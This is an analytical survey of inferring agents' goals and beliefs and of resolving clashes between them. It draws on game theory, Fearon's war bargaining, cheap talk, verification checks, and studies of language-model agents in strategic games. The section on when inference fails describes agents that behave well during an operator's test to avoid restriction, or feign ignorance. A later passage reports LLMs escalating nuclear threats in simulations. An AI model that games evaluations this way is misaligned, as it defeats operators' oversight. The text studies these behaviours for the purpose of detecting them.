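| Agent's type | Chance it gives to the partner sharing | Probability before the grab | Chance that such an agent grabs | Probability after the grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 0.9 | 63% | 20% | 28% |
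| Sharing | 0.4 | 27% | 83% | 51% |
| Grabbing | 0.9 | 7% | 90% | 14% |
| Grabbing | 0.4 | 3% | 96% | 7% |

One grab raises the probability of a grabbing type from 10 to 21 per cent and the probability of the pessimistic belief from 30 to 57 per cent. The 21 per cent is lower than the earlier 27 per cent mainly because optimistic sharing types now sometimes grab by mistake.

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a television game in which two players each choose to split or steal a pot of money. A player who steals while the other splits takes everything, but if both steal, neither gets anything. From a single choice, the model infers what the player expected the opponent to do and how much the player cared about money, fairness and reputation. Its inferences closely resembled those of human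 observers, but the study did not test whether the model or the observers were right about real players, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

The analyst also needs to know what an agent was responding to. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) simulate players that infer each other's goals as they interact. Selfish players value only their own payoffs, while altruistic players value everyone's equally. A third type, the reciprocator, values another player's payoff in proportion to how likely it thinks that player is to be a reciprocator too.

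In one of their games, a player can pay 1 to give another player 3. Suppose Alice moves first and keeps her money. A reciprocator would have given, because it starts with a probability of one half that its partner is also a reciprocator and so values giving at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. If Bob starts with a probability of one quarter for each of the other types and assumes an error rate of 2.5 per cent, he should now be 96 per cent sure that Alice is selfish. But if Bob had moved first and kept his money, a reciprocator in Alice's position would take him for selfish and keep its money too. Seeing Alice keep her money would then raise the probability that she is selfish only from 25 to 33 per cent.

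Bob can interpret Alice's action only if he knows what she believes about him. The simulated players avoided an endless series of beliefs about beliefs by working out what an outsider would conclude from the events both players had seen. They often recognised a selfish partner after a few interactions, but took longer to tell reciprocators from altruists, because both cooperate at first.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also let the more successful types spread through a population. When pairs played nine games together, reciprocators did better than selfish players as long as fewer than 30 per cent of actions were errors. Reciprocators were much more vulnerable to observation errors. In a version where players met only once but watched everyone else's games, selfish players took over when the observation error rate reached 7.5 per cent. Observation errors lead players to form different beliefs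 while each assumes that everyone saw the same events. These figures show which types prosper, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately players infer each other's goals.

Exact inverse planning can be too slow outside small games. According to *MindZero* (2026), this is because there may be infinitely many possible explanations, and calculating how likely an action is under each one requires working out what the agent would plan. The paper's method trains a language model to propose explanations and their probabilities directly.

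A model trained to infer beliefs may still be poor at identifying false ones. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians who may wrongly believe that some of 24 destinations are closed. The paper's program learns from examples labelled with the pedestrians' actual beliefs. It classifies 76.1 per cent of beliefs correctly, but most of these are correct beliefs that a place is open. For false beliefs, it scores only 33.3 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

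Removing the program's belief component changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point. A program can therefore predict what agents will do without having learned much about their false beliefs. An engineer who needs to know whether a conflict rests on a false belief should test the inferred beliefs separately from the predicted actions.

### When the inference goes wrong

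An agent that knows about the test may try to mislead the analyst. Suppose 60 per cent of the grabbing types share during the information test because they expect the operator to restrict agents that grab. Out of 100 agents, 6 grabbing types and 24.3 fearful sharing types would then grab at first and share after seeing the evidence. An agent that switches from grabbing to sharing would therefore have a 20 per cent chance of being a grabbing type, whereas the original calculation puts that chance at zero.

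*Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) notes, drawing on research on strategic communication, that an agent can also gain by acting as if it had less information than it does. A grabbing type could ignore the evidence and let the analyst conclude that the evidence never reached it. The analyst can reduce these problems by confirming that the evidence arrived and making the test look like an ordinary encounter. The selfish players in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations do not pose this difficulty, because they maximise their payoff in each game separately and never cooperate early to win trust.

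Inferences can also go wrong when an agent doesn't choose the best action given its beliefs. Across 13 games in *S Equilibrium* (2023), only 63.8 per cent of people's choices were best replies to the beliefs they stated. Inverse planning can allow for random mistakes by using a lower β, but systematic departures are harder to handle. For example, a sharing type that always protects itself against the worst case will keep grabbing unless the evidence completely rules out a grab by its partner. The analyst would probably mistake it for a grabbing type.

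The most serious errors occur when the true explanation is missing from the model, and more data can then make a wrong explanation look almost certain. Suppose 5 of the 100 agents have a bug that makes them grab every time, whatever they want or believe, and all 5 are among the 63 sharing types that would otherwise share. After the second grab, an analyst who does not know about the bug calculates a 79 per cent probability of a grabbing type, but the correct figure is 0.10/0.177, or 56 per cent. If new evidence again persuades nine tenths of the remaining fearful sharing types to share, a third grab raises the analyst's estimate to 97 per cent, but the correct figure only to 65 per cent.

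*AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of the agent and then adjusts it automatically, instead of using one that a researcher fixed in advance. This may help if the first model explains the agent's behaviour poorly. But in the bug example, the model explains every grab well, so the data would not prompt an adjustment.

The analyst needs a test in which a grabbing type and an agent with the bug would act differently. The operator could deduct 2 points for each grab while again showing the agent that its partner will share. A grabbing type would get 3 points from grabbing and 4 from sharing, so it would share, while an agent with the bug would still grab.

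## Choosing a remedy: sharing information, proving it, or bargaining

A remedy has to fit the cause of the clash. Damm and colleagues arrange the remedies for two vehicles in four steps, which the vehicles follow in order until car A has a plan that works in every world it still considers possible.

| Cause of the clash | What would help | Step |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's readings are missing or contradictory | The other agent's observations | 1. Share observations |
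| The goals are compatible, but an agent does not know which plan the other will follow | The other agent's plan | 2. Share planned strategies |
| An agent is wrong about the other's goal | The other agent's goal | 3. Share goals |
| No joint strategy meets both agents' goals | A decision about which goals to drop | 4. Agree which goals to give up |

### The four steps on the highway

Car A again wants to pull out behind car B if B is fast and ahead of it if B is slow, but A's sensors give conflicting readings of B's speed. At the first step, B reports that it is fast. A trusts this report more than its own sensors, so it dismisses the worlds in which B is slow and plans to pull out once B has passed.

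The second step deals with uncertainty about the future. Suppose A already believes that B is fast, but B is far enough away that it could still brake heavily. If B did brake, A would rather pull out in front. A asks whether B plans to slow down. B answers that it does not, and A again has a plan that works.

In the third case, B does not tell A whether it will slow down. A then asks B to respect A's goals. A prefers B to stay fast, and B agrees to adopt this goal.

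Each step requires more cooperation and leaves the agents less privacy. A could have measured B's speed with better sensors. B's plan is private, and announcing it also limits B, which can no longer brake without breaking that commitment. Sharing B's goal reveals still more, since A could use it to predict B's behaviour in other situations. At the fourth step, at least one car gives up part of its preferred outcome.

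In the third step, B adopts A's goal, which is more than an exchange of information, as Damm and colleagues acknowledge. If B had only disclosed its own goal, such as reaching its exit quickly, A could have inferred that B would not brake, and only A's belief would have changed. Adopting A's goal changes what B is trying to do. If B had a reason to slow down, such as saving fuel, it gave up that benefit to resolve the conflict. An engineer who sees a conflict end at this step therefore can't conclude that the agents only believed they were in conflict. The agents' log should use separate entries for "this is my goal" and "I adopt your goal".

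The fixed order protects privacy, but a builder who already has a diagnosis can skip steps. In the processor pool, B can bind itself to a plan by making a final reservation for half the processors. This reassures even a wary-2 agent, whose doubt is about B's beliefs. None of the four steps has the agents exchange beliefs about beliefs, so a binding plan is the best remedy here. But B gets nothing if it binds itself first and A turns out to be a grabbing type.

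Two agents can also get stuck while asking each other for information. A may be unable to announce its plan until it knows B's, while B is waiting for A's. Damm and colleagues leave such deadlocks out of their analysis and say a practical version would need time limits and monitors.

The argument that the process always ends assumes that sharing information only removes worlds from consideration. This is harmless if the messages are true, but a false message can remove the true world, and A may then overlook an actual conflict. B may have a reason to lie. If B is slow but claims to be fast, A may wait behind the obstacle instead of pulling out ahead of B.

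### Why an honest message may not be believed

The political scientist James Fearon studied the same difficulty between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts by observing that war is costly, so both sides should prefer some settlement to fighting. Suppose two states have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

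A rationalist explanation of war therefore has to include a reason why the two sides cannot find or keep such a bargain. A lack of information is not enough, because they could ask each other. Fearon finds two reasons convincing. The first is that states have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. The second is that they could find a bargain, but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later. He finds a third reason, that the disputed thing cannot be divided, less convincing because states can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts.

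In Fearon's model, state A decides how much to take and state B decides whether to fight. B may first announce what it would fight for. If the announcement doesn't itself affect B's payoff, it doesn't change A's demand, unless A chooses among demands at random. If some announcement led A to take less, B would make it whether or not it was willing to fight, so A would learn nothing from it.

True warnings can fail for the same reason. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to give such a warning even if it did not intend to fight.

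Sometimes an agent could prove its claim but would be worse off for doing so. Before the war of 1904, Russia was confident of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia about both armies. It could not have convinced Russia by announcing how good its own forces were, and states rarely publish their war plans, because an enemy who knows them can prepare. An autonomous agent faces a similar choice if it can prove what it will do only by revealing a program that others could exploit.

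### How good a check has to be

In the processor pool, the liar wants to look more peaceful than it is. Suppose A gives probability 0.4 to B being a grabbing type. Before they act, B may send the message "I share". Sharing types always send it and then share, while grabbing types send it with probability m and then grab. After hearing the message, A gives this probability to B being a sharing type:

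0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4m)

A shares only if this is at least 2/3, which requires m to be at most 0.75.

But a grabbing type has an incentive to send the message, because it gets 5 if A believes it and 2 if not. So m is 1, the probability stays at 0.6, and A grabs, as it would have without the message.

Suppose A can check the message, perhaps by inspecting B's job queue, and the check exposes some false claims but never rejects a true one. To work, it has to expose at least a quarter of the false claims, so that no more than 75 per cent of grabbing types pass. Exposed liars get 2, the same as if they had told the truth, so grabbing types keep lying and the check helps only by catching them.

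A check that only just meets this standard gives A little benefit. Of 100 possible partners, 60 sharing types and 30 grabbing types pass, so a third of the agents that A now trusts will grab from it. A's average payoff is 2.6, the same as it would get by always grabbing if sharing types still shared. A perfect check would raise it to 3.2. Honest sharing types benefit most from a weak check because A now shares with them, so they have more reason than A to pay for it.

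The required quality rises quickly with A's suspicion. If A initially assigns probability p to facing a grabbing type, it can tolerate letting through at most a fraction (1 − p)/(2p) of false claims.

| A's initial probability of a grabbing type | False claims the check must expose |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 94% |

If the check also rejects 10 per cent of true claims, it has to expose about 33 per cent of false ones when p is 0.4, and A will grab from honest agents whose claims fail the check.

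Fearon's alternative to checking is a costly signal, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. A signal is informative only if it is costly enough to deter the types the sender wants to be distinguished from. Even then, it may not remove the danger of war, because states can signal resolve through actions that themselves risk war.

In the pool example, B could not show that it intends to share simply by spending resources. If A believes B's message, a sharing type's payoff rises from 2 to 4 and a grabbing type's from 2 to 5, so any loss large enough to keep grabbing types from sending the signal would also deter sharing types. The loss has to fall mainly on grabbing types. Giving up the right to reserve more than half the pool does this, because an agent that intends to share loses nothing by it.

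If agents can prove their goals without any effort, silence also becomes informative. Every sharing type would provide the proof, so A could infer that an agent without one is a grabbing type. This inference fails when agents have other reasons to refuse. Baliga and Sjostrom, in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, consider a small country that can refuse arms inspections. Keeping a larger country unsure whether it has weapons is a substitute for acquiring them, so the small country has less incentive to arm. Forcing inspections could therefore increase the danger they were meant to reduce. However, ambiguity does not always protect the country from attack, and in the pool a wary agent would still be afraid after a refusal.

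### When unverified talk helps

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that neither bind the sender nor directly reduce the sender's payoff. Baliga and Sjöström show that cheap talk can stop the arms race in which a small fear spreads until every country builds weapons, even though the calculation for the pool suggests that cheap talk is useless.

In their model, both countries say "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same time and then decide whether to build. Countries fall into three groups according to their cost of building. The very tough have the lowest costs and include those that build regardless of what the other does. The fairly tough have slightly higher costs, and the rest are normal. Only the fairly tough say "Hawk".

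| Messages | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Both say "Hawk" | Neither builds |
| One says "Hawk", the other "Dove" | Both build |
| Both say "Dove" | Normal countries do not build, very tough ones do |

No country gains by changing its message. A very tough country mainly wants the other to stay unarmed, and "Dove" makes this more likely. A normal country says "Dove" because "Hawk" would draw it into more arms races. A fairly tough country cares most about avoiding a mismatch. It says "Hawk" because it then learns exactly what the other will do, even though it ends up in an arms race more often.

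Before the talk, fear spread from each country to those with slightly higher costs. Fairly tough countries don't say "Dove", which leaves a gap in costs among the countries that do, and fear can no longer spread across it. Normal countries can then risk not building, provided that very tough ones are rare.

The talk greatly reduces building but does not eliminate it. With the earlier numbers, under which building is dominant for 1 per cent of countries, about 14 per cent of countries are very tough and 6 per cent are fairly tough in the model. Neither country builds in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with none before the talk. In 22 per cent of pairs, a very tough country arms against a normal one that trusted it. If building is dominant for only 0.1 per cent of countries, neither country builds in about 86 per cent of pairs. The same model also has an equilibrium in which countries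 ignore all messages.

The talk never exposes the most dangerous countries, because they say "Dove" like the normal ones. Baliga and Sjöström point out that no equilibrium that sometimes avoids an arms race can make the most dangerous countries reveal themselves. The messages are informative because the fairly tough countries value certainty enough to accept more arms races.

The processor pool has no such middle group, because all sharing types have the same payoffs. If some of them sent a different message, grabbing types would make up an even larger proportion of those still saying "I share". The result also requires the danger to be rare, and A's initial fear of 0.4 is far too high. Cheap talk doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma either, because both agents want to grab regardless of what they hear.

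Words can also be informative if they provoke a reaction that harms the speaker. In Trager's (2010) *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm, such as arm or look for new allies. An adversary's cheap talk can then affect how others see its intentions. A builder should therefore consider how the listener can respond before dismissing unverified messages.

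### Promises and conditional disclosure

Full information does not solve Fearon's commitment problem, in which two agents cannot rely on each other's promises. Two grabbing types would both gain from an agreement to share, but each could then gain more by breaking it, even if both are completely honest about their goals.

An operator that can penalize grabbing can solve the problem. A penalty between 1 and 2 points makes a grabbing type prefer sharing with a sharer, though it will still grab if it expects the other agent to grab. If the penalty exceeds 2 points, every agent does best by sharing, whatever it believes. The operator then doesn't need to find out whether the conflict was actual or mistaken, but it must detect every grab.

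Without an operator, future encounters can play the same role. Suppose two grabbing types share until one of them grabs, and from then on both always grab. An agent that grabs first gains 1 point now but loses 2 in every later encounter. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting again after each encounter is at least one third.

Agents may also need a commitment before they can safely disclose anything. Suppose A needs at least 40 of the pool's 100 processors and B needs at least 30, and each would like more. If B proves that 30 are enough, A can offer it 31 and keep the rest. If both hide their needs, each may demand 60, and the negotiation fails even though meeting both needs would leave 30 processors to spare.

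With conditional disclosure, B's program reveals B's need only if A's program is committed to revealing A's need and dividing the spare processors equally. A then gets 55 and B gets 45. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have studied this idea for computer agents that can make conditional commitments. It suits programs better than people because one program can inspect another. But B has to be sure that A will run the program it shows, and that the stated needs are genuine.

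### Confirming a message over an unreliable channel

A true and credible message may still get lost. In 1989, Ariel Rubinstein used his electronic mail game to show that confirmations do not necessarily solve this problem.

We can apply a version of the game to the pool. On most days, an urgent workload means that each agent does best by grabbing. On the other, "normal" days, both have the payoffs of a sharing type. Only A can see which kind of day it is. On a normal day, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

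If B receives nothing, it is probably an urgent day, so B grabs. If A sends its first message and receives no confirmation, either the message or the confirmation was lost. The chance that the message was lost is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or just over 50 per cent, and if it was lost, B will grab. The chance that B shares is therefore less than 50 per cent. A needs it to be at least 2/3, so A grabs too.

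The same reasoning applies to B if it has received one message and sent one confirmation without getting a reply. B's confirmation probably got lost, which would leave A in the position just described, where A grabs, so B grabs too. The argument repeats for every later message. Even after a hundred confirmations, both agents grab on a day when both know that sharing would be better.

The difficulty arises because the exchange has no fixed end. Suppose instead that A sends a single message and B never confirms it. A has a 99 per cent chance of reaching B, so its expected payoff is 3.96 from sharing and 2.99 from grabbing. A therefore shares, B shares whenever it receives the message, and both share on 99 per cent of normal days. If B sends one confirmation and A waits for it before sharing, both share on 98 per cent of normal days. Designers should therefore fix the last message in advance,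 so that neither agent treats the lack of a reply to it as evidence.

### Actions that change only beliefs

Announcements, demonstrations and leaks don't change the situation, but they may change what others do. Kato works out whether such actions push an agent toward leaving the present state or staying in it.

Suppose two grabbing types are both sharing, and A holds back only because B could respond to a grab. Sharing becomes more stable if A gets evidence that B can respond or that A's grab would fail, and less stable if A gets evidence for the opposite of either. A remedy that informs A about its own powers can therefore start the clash it was meant to prevent.

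The effect also depends on how A handles contradictory evidence. In Kato's example, one party considers a move, a second may punish it, and a third would welcome it. In the pool, B could demonstrate that it can respond, while a third agent could leak a claim that B cannot.

| How A treats contradictory evidence | A has evidence only that B cannot respond, and B demonstrates that it can | A has evidence only that B can respond, and a leak suggests that it cannot |
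|---|---|---|
| B's response counts as available | A now expects a response and keeps sharing | No effect |
| B's response counts as unavailable | No effect | A no longer expects a response and may grab |

So the same demonstration can deter one agent and have no effect on another. Agents in this framework gain evidence but never lose it, so repeating the demonstration or the leak has no further effect.

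Ambiguity can keep the peace. In another of Kato's examples, two powers each consider an encroachment, and a third party might side with the victim. The third party lets both powers believe that it may favour either of them. Although it would actually do nothing, both powers see a reason to hold back if they treat contradictory evidence about its intentions as a credible threat. Neither sees such a reason if they dismiss that evidence.

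Agents may also interpret the same message differently. According to one account of the 1995 DVD negotiation, IBM told both camps by late July that it was ready to endorse one of the two formats. In Kato's reconstruction, the camp behind the other format took this as pressure to compromise, while the favoured camp took it as support and so no longer had reason to fear launching alone. In another account, the two camps received different messages, so the case shows how one message could be interpreted in two ways but doesn't establish that this happened.

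These results describe how an agent judges stability, whether or not the evidence it receives is true, so a bluff can have the same effect as a fact. A builder who wants to correct mistaken beliefs should therefore record both whether A stopped grabbing and whether the announcement made A's beliefs more accurate.

### Bargaining over goals

When the conflict is actual, the agents must choose which goals to give up. In Damm and colleagues' last highway case, both cars want above all to avoid a collision. A also wants to drive fast and change lane immediately, while B wants to drive fast, and doing so would prevent A's lane change. The cars apply a single weight function to both cars' goals and choose the highest-valued combination that some joint strategy can achieve.

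Suppose avoiding a collision is worth 10, B's speed is worth 4, A's lane change 2, and A's speed 1, and any combination with a collision is worth nothing.

| Goals met, besides avoiding a collision | Can the cars achieve them? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All the others | No | 17 |
| B drives fast | Yes | 14 |
| A changes lane and drives fast | Yes, if B brakes | 13 |

B keeps its speed and A waits, as in the original example, where B has priority because it is in the fast lane. If the lane change were worth 4 instead of 2, A's combination would be worth 15 and B would have to brake.

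Whoever sets the weights decides the outcome. Damm and colleagues say the weights must reflect moral, ethical and legal considerations, but they leave open who should set them. If each car reported the value of its own goals, both would exaggerate, for the same reason Fearon's states do. An authority outside the negotiation could set the weights instead, and Damm and colleagues concede that their procedure may not find a resolution without an outside arbiter.

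The builder also has to include goals that allow for compromise. If two grabbing types each have only the goal "have the whole pool", the highest-valued achievable combination gives it all to one of them. Their payoffs then total 5, but would total 8 if they shared. Adding the goal "have at least half the pool" to each list, with a suitable weight, lets the procedure find the better outcome.

More information can make agreement harder by revealing a conflict that one side had not noticed. If A shares because it believes B is a sharing type, an honest statement from a grabbing B would lead A to grab too. A would then get 2 instead of 0, but B would get 2 instead of 5.

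Information can also change what each side is willing to accept. In Fearon's example, an even split of the $100 is better for both states than war if they believe they are equally likely to win. If they learn that A would win nine times out of ten, war is worth $70 to A, so A will reject the even split. Peaceful settlements still exist, because B would now rather accept very little than fight. But if an even split is the only settlement available, learning the odds causes a war that would not otherwise have happened.

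This is a reason to agree on the weights early. Before any jobs arrive, two schedulers can both accept a rule that the more urgent job goes first, since each expects to benefit about half the time. Once they know whose job is more urgent, the scheduler with the less urgent job has no reason to accept the rule unless it expects to benefit from the rule later.

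## Applying the method to agents built on language models

A designer wrote down the payoffs and beliefs of the schedulers in the processor pool. Many newer agents instead consist of a large language model, a program trained to continue text, with written instructions and tools that let it act. Such an agent has no payoff table or list of beliefs for a developer to copy, so the developer has to infer its payoffs and beliefs from other evidence.

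### What stands in for goals and beliefs

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The goal somebody tried to give the agent | The agent may not pursue that goal |
| Stated beliefs | What the agent answers when asked what its partner wants, knows or will do | Something else may guide its actions |
| Choices | Which goals and beliefs would explain its behaviour | Several combinations may fit, and so may a habit |
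| Internal representations | What information about the partner the model contains when it chooses | The model may not use that information |

Internal representations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers read them by training a probe, a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict a fact, such as the opponent's strategy. If the probe also works in new games, the model contained the information. Training a probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell use of a model usually don't provide.

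An agent's choices can differ from its instructions. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who may send some back. Standard theory predicts that a selfish sender keeps everything in a single round, because a selfish receiver would return nothing. However, *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4 sent 23 per cent when told to be selfish. Developers have since replaced that model, but the result is a reason not to infer an agent's payoffs directly from its instructions.

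A model's stated beliefs can also differ from its internal representations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) in repeated two-action games, a version of poker, and The Chameleon, a word game in which one player doesn't know the secret word. They asked each model about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and trained probes to predict the same facts from its internal representations. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

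A probe might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple formulas directly on the information in the prompt. These formulas did about as well as the probes at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, but stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type. This indicates that the model had computed part of the answer, at least for the opponent's type.

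### Do the agents form correct beliefs about others?

Inferring an opponent's goal proved harder than inferring its habits. In another experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, the model had to infer from an opponent's past actions which of two types the opponent was. When the prompt gave each type's strategy, the larger models were more than 75 per cent accurate. Their accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type used different strategies in "blue" and "red" rounds.

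In the hardest version, the types differed only in their payoffs. The model had to work out how each type would play in equilibrium and compare this with the opponent's actions. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, sometimes almost to chance. The three versions differ in more than the number of reasoning steps, so the results don't isolate what makes this one hard. But this version most resembles telling a sharing type from a grabbing type.

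The models also got worse at revising their beliefs as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. In the two-action games, the correlation between the two for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and the changes became too small.

A small shortfall in updating can change what an agent does in the processor pool. Suppose a sharing type thinks its partner is equally likely to be a sharing type or a grabbing type, then sees evidence that is three times as likely from a sharing type. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the partner is a sharing type to 75 per cent. This is above the two-thirds threshold, so the agent shares if it expects sharing types to share. If its log odds change by only half as much as they should, the probability rises to only 63 per cent and the agent still grabs.

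Stated beliefs were inaccurate in a separate set of games with hidden information. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared the stated beliefs of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with the beliefs that would be correct if their opponents played an equilibrium strategy. The stated beliefs closed only 16 to 29 per cent of the gap between treating all possibilities as equally likely and the correct belief.

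Beliefs about beliefs are harder to test. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) describes agents that construct a perceived game before they act. In the paper's two-player guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two thirds of the average wins. The agent first explains in writing what it expects its opponent to guess. The language model then counts the nested points of view in this explanation, such as "she thinks that I think", before the agent picks its own number.

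The guess is a second measure of how many steps ahead a player reasons. A player who reasons zero steps ahead is assumed to pick 50, and each further step multiplies the guess by two thirds. The researchers ran 25 rounds with each model and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on people.

| Player | Average guess | Depth implied by the guess | Average depth counted in the explanations |
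|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.8 | Not measured |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.5 | Not measured |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

GPT-4o's guesses imply much deeper reasoning than Haiku's, although their explanations contain about the same number of steps. A low guess is also weak evidence of what a player believes about the opponent, because the smaller number always wins in a two-player game, which makes 0 a safe choice whatever the opponent does. About 10 per cent of the students and 36 per cent of the professionals chose 0, but none of the model agents did. Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data mostly covers games with more players, in which 0 is not an obvious choice.

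These models are now old. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) followed up with 25 agent designs and more than 2,000 samples of reasoning in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*. They found that adding human-inspired structure can make agents play more like people, but more complex designs did not always do so, and the benefit depended on the underlying model.

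*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nested beliefs in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and versions of Gemini. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated household where agents see different rooms and can send few messages. Afterwards, each agent answers questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Some tasks involve three levels, where one agent has to know that a second knows that a third knows something. On the harder half of the tasks, the seven models passed the questions in 45 per cent of attempts on average, and the best model did so in 63 per cent.

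Models can also misread each other's intentions in longer interactions. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2 treated Claude's nuclear threats as a possible mistake when they were the start of a deliberate escalation. In another exchange, Claude expected GPT to make only a nuclear demonstration, but GPT escalated dramatically. These examples don't show how often such misreadings happen.

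### Do their actions follow from their beliefs?

A model can have an accurate belief and still act against it. Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best reply to each model's internal belief in 1,000 two-action games. That reply would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95 per cent of the games. Llama's play closed only 34 per cent of the gap between choosing at random and the best possible play. They found the same pattern when they used the models' stated beliefs instead.

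The name of the action caused part of the problem. The models often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was called "A", but a much lower one when it was called "B". They still preferred "A" when the researchers changed the order of the options. Someone who inferred goals from these choices might conclude that the model wanted whatever outcome "A" led to.

Newer models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

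The stated beliefs in *Instrumenting Failure* also predicted actions poorly. Qwen and Mistral chose the best reply to their stated beliefs more often than chance, by 19 and 17 percentage points, but OLMo did not. The comparison is flawed because the belief prompt described an opponent that nobody could exploit and the action prompt did not. A model's answers to the two prompts may therefore have been based on different opponents.

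*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between an agent's beliefs and its actions as the expected value of the best action under those beliefs minus that of the action it takes. For example, a sharing type that believes its partner is 90 per cent likely to share expects 3.6 from sharing and 2.9 from grabbing. If it grabs anyway, the gap is 0.7.

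They applied this to gpt-oss-20b in a grid where the model has to fetch a key and open a door. There is no other agent, so the experiment tests only the step from belief to action. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.27 when it could reason first. The probes' estimates of the model's location became less accurate after reasoning, so the smaller gap did not come from more precise beliefs.

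That is some evidence for letting agents reason before they act, but the written reasoning is an unreliable record of when an agent decides. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through, and almost always before the model stated a decision. The written reasoning still affected the choice, since inserting reasoning from a different decision changed the action.

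Juneja and colleagues argue that models can often report what a partner knows but cannot reliably use that information. On the study's harder tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts. Average success rates ranged from 3 to 8 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for questions about beliefs.

The results on the standard tasks weaken this claim. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5 per cent of attempts but passed the belief questions in only 27.5 per cent, and Gemini-Pro showed a similar pattern. The harder tasks were generated from more examples that models had failed, which probably widened the gap between answering belief questions and completing tasks. A task counts as complete when the objects are in the right state, so agents can succeed without knowing what their partners know.

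In 37 of 40 inspected failures, the agents had mishandled what others knew or could do. In one case, an agent knew which cabinet to use but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

### Does information about a partner change their play?

In theory, information about the other agent should change what a sharing type does but not what a grabbing type does. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found a similar pattern in games against fixed opponents. When the opponent copied the model's last move, the best reply was to cooperate. The model misidentified this opponent in almost half of the rounds, but learned to cooperate when it identified the opponent correctly. When the opponent played at random, the best reply was to defect. The model recognised this opponent only 26 per cent of the time but chose the best action 87 per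 cent of the time, because it tended to defect when unsure. However, the researchers did not give the model the correct beliefs, so something else about the successful games may explain both the beliefs and the cooperation.

Asking language model agents to predict the other player's move before choosing their own can help them coordinate. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Akata and colleagues in which models coordinated significantly better in this game when they made such a prediction first. A question meant to measure an agent's beliefs can therefore change how it plays.

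Results from the prisoner's dilemma fit the theory less well. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 29 per cent when partners kept changing, since they could no longer reward or punish the same person. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated at high rates either way, and Llama and Phi cooperated more when partners changed. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's cooperation also hardly changed with the payoffs. A habit of cooperating explains this better than a calculation about the partner does.

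*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives models playing a prisoner's dilemma a score for how similar their partner is to them, and this score can lead them to cooperate. Multiplying all payoffs by the same factor made no real difference, as theory predicts. When cooperation benefited the partner more, the models cooperated at lower similarity scores.

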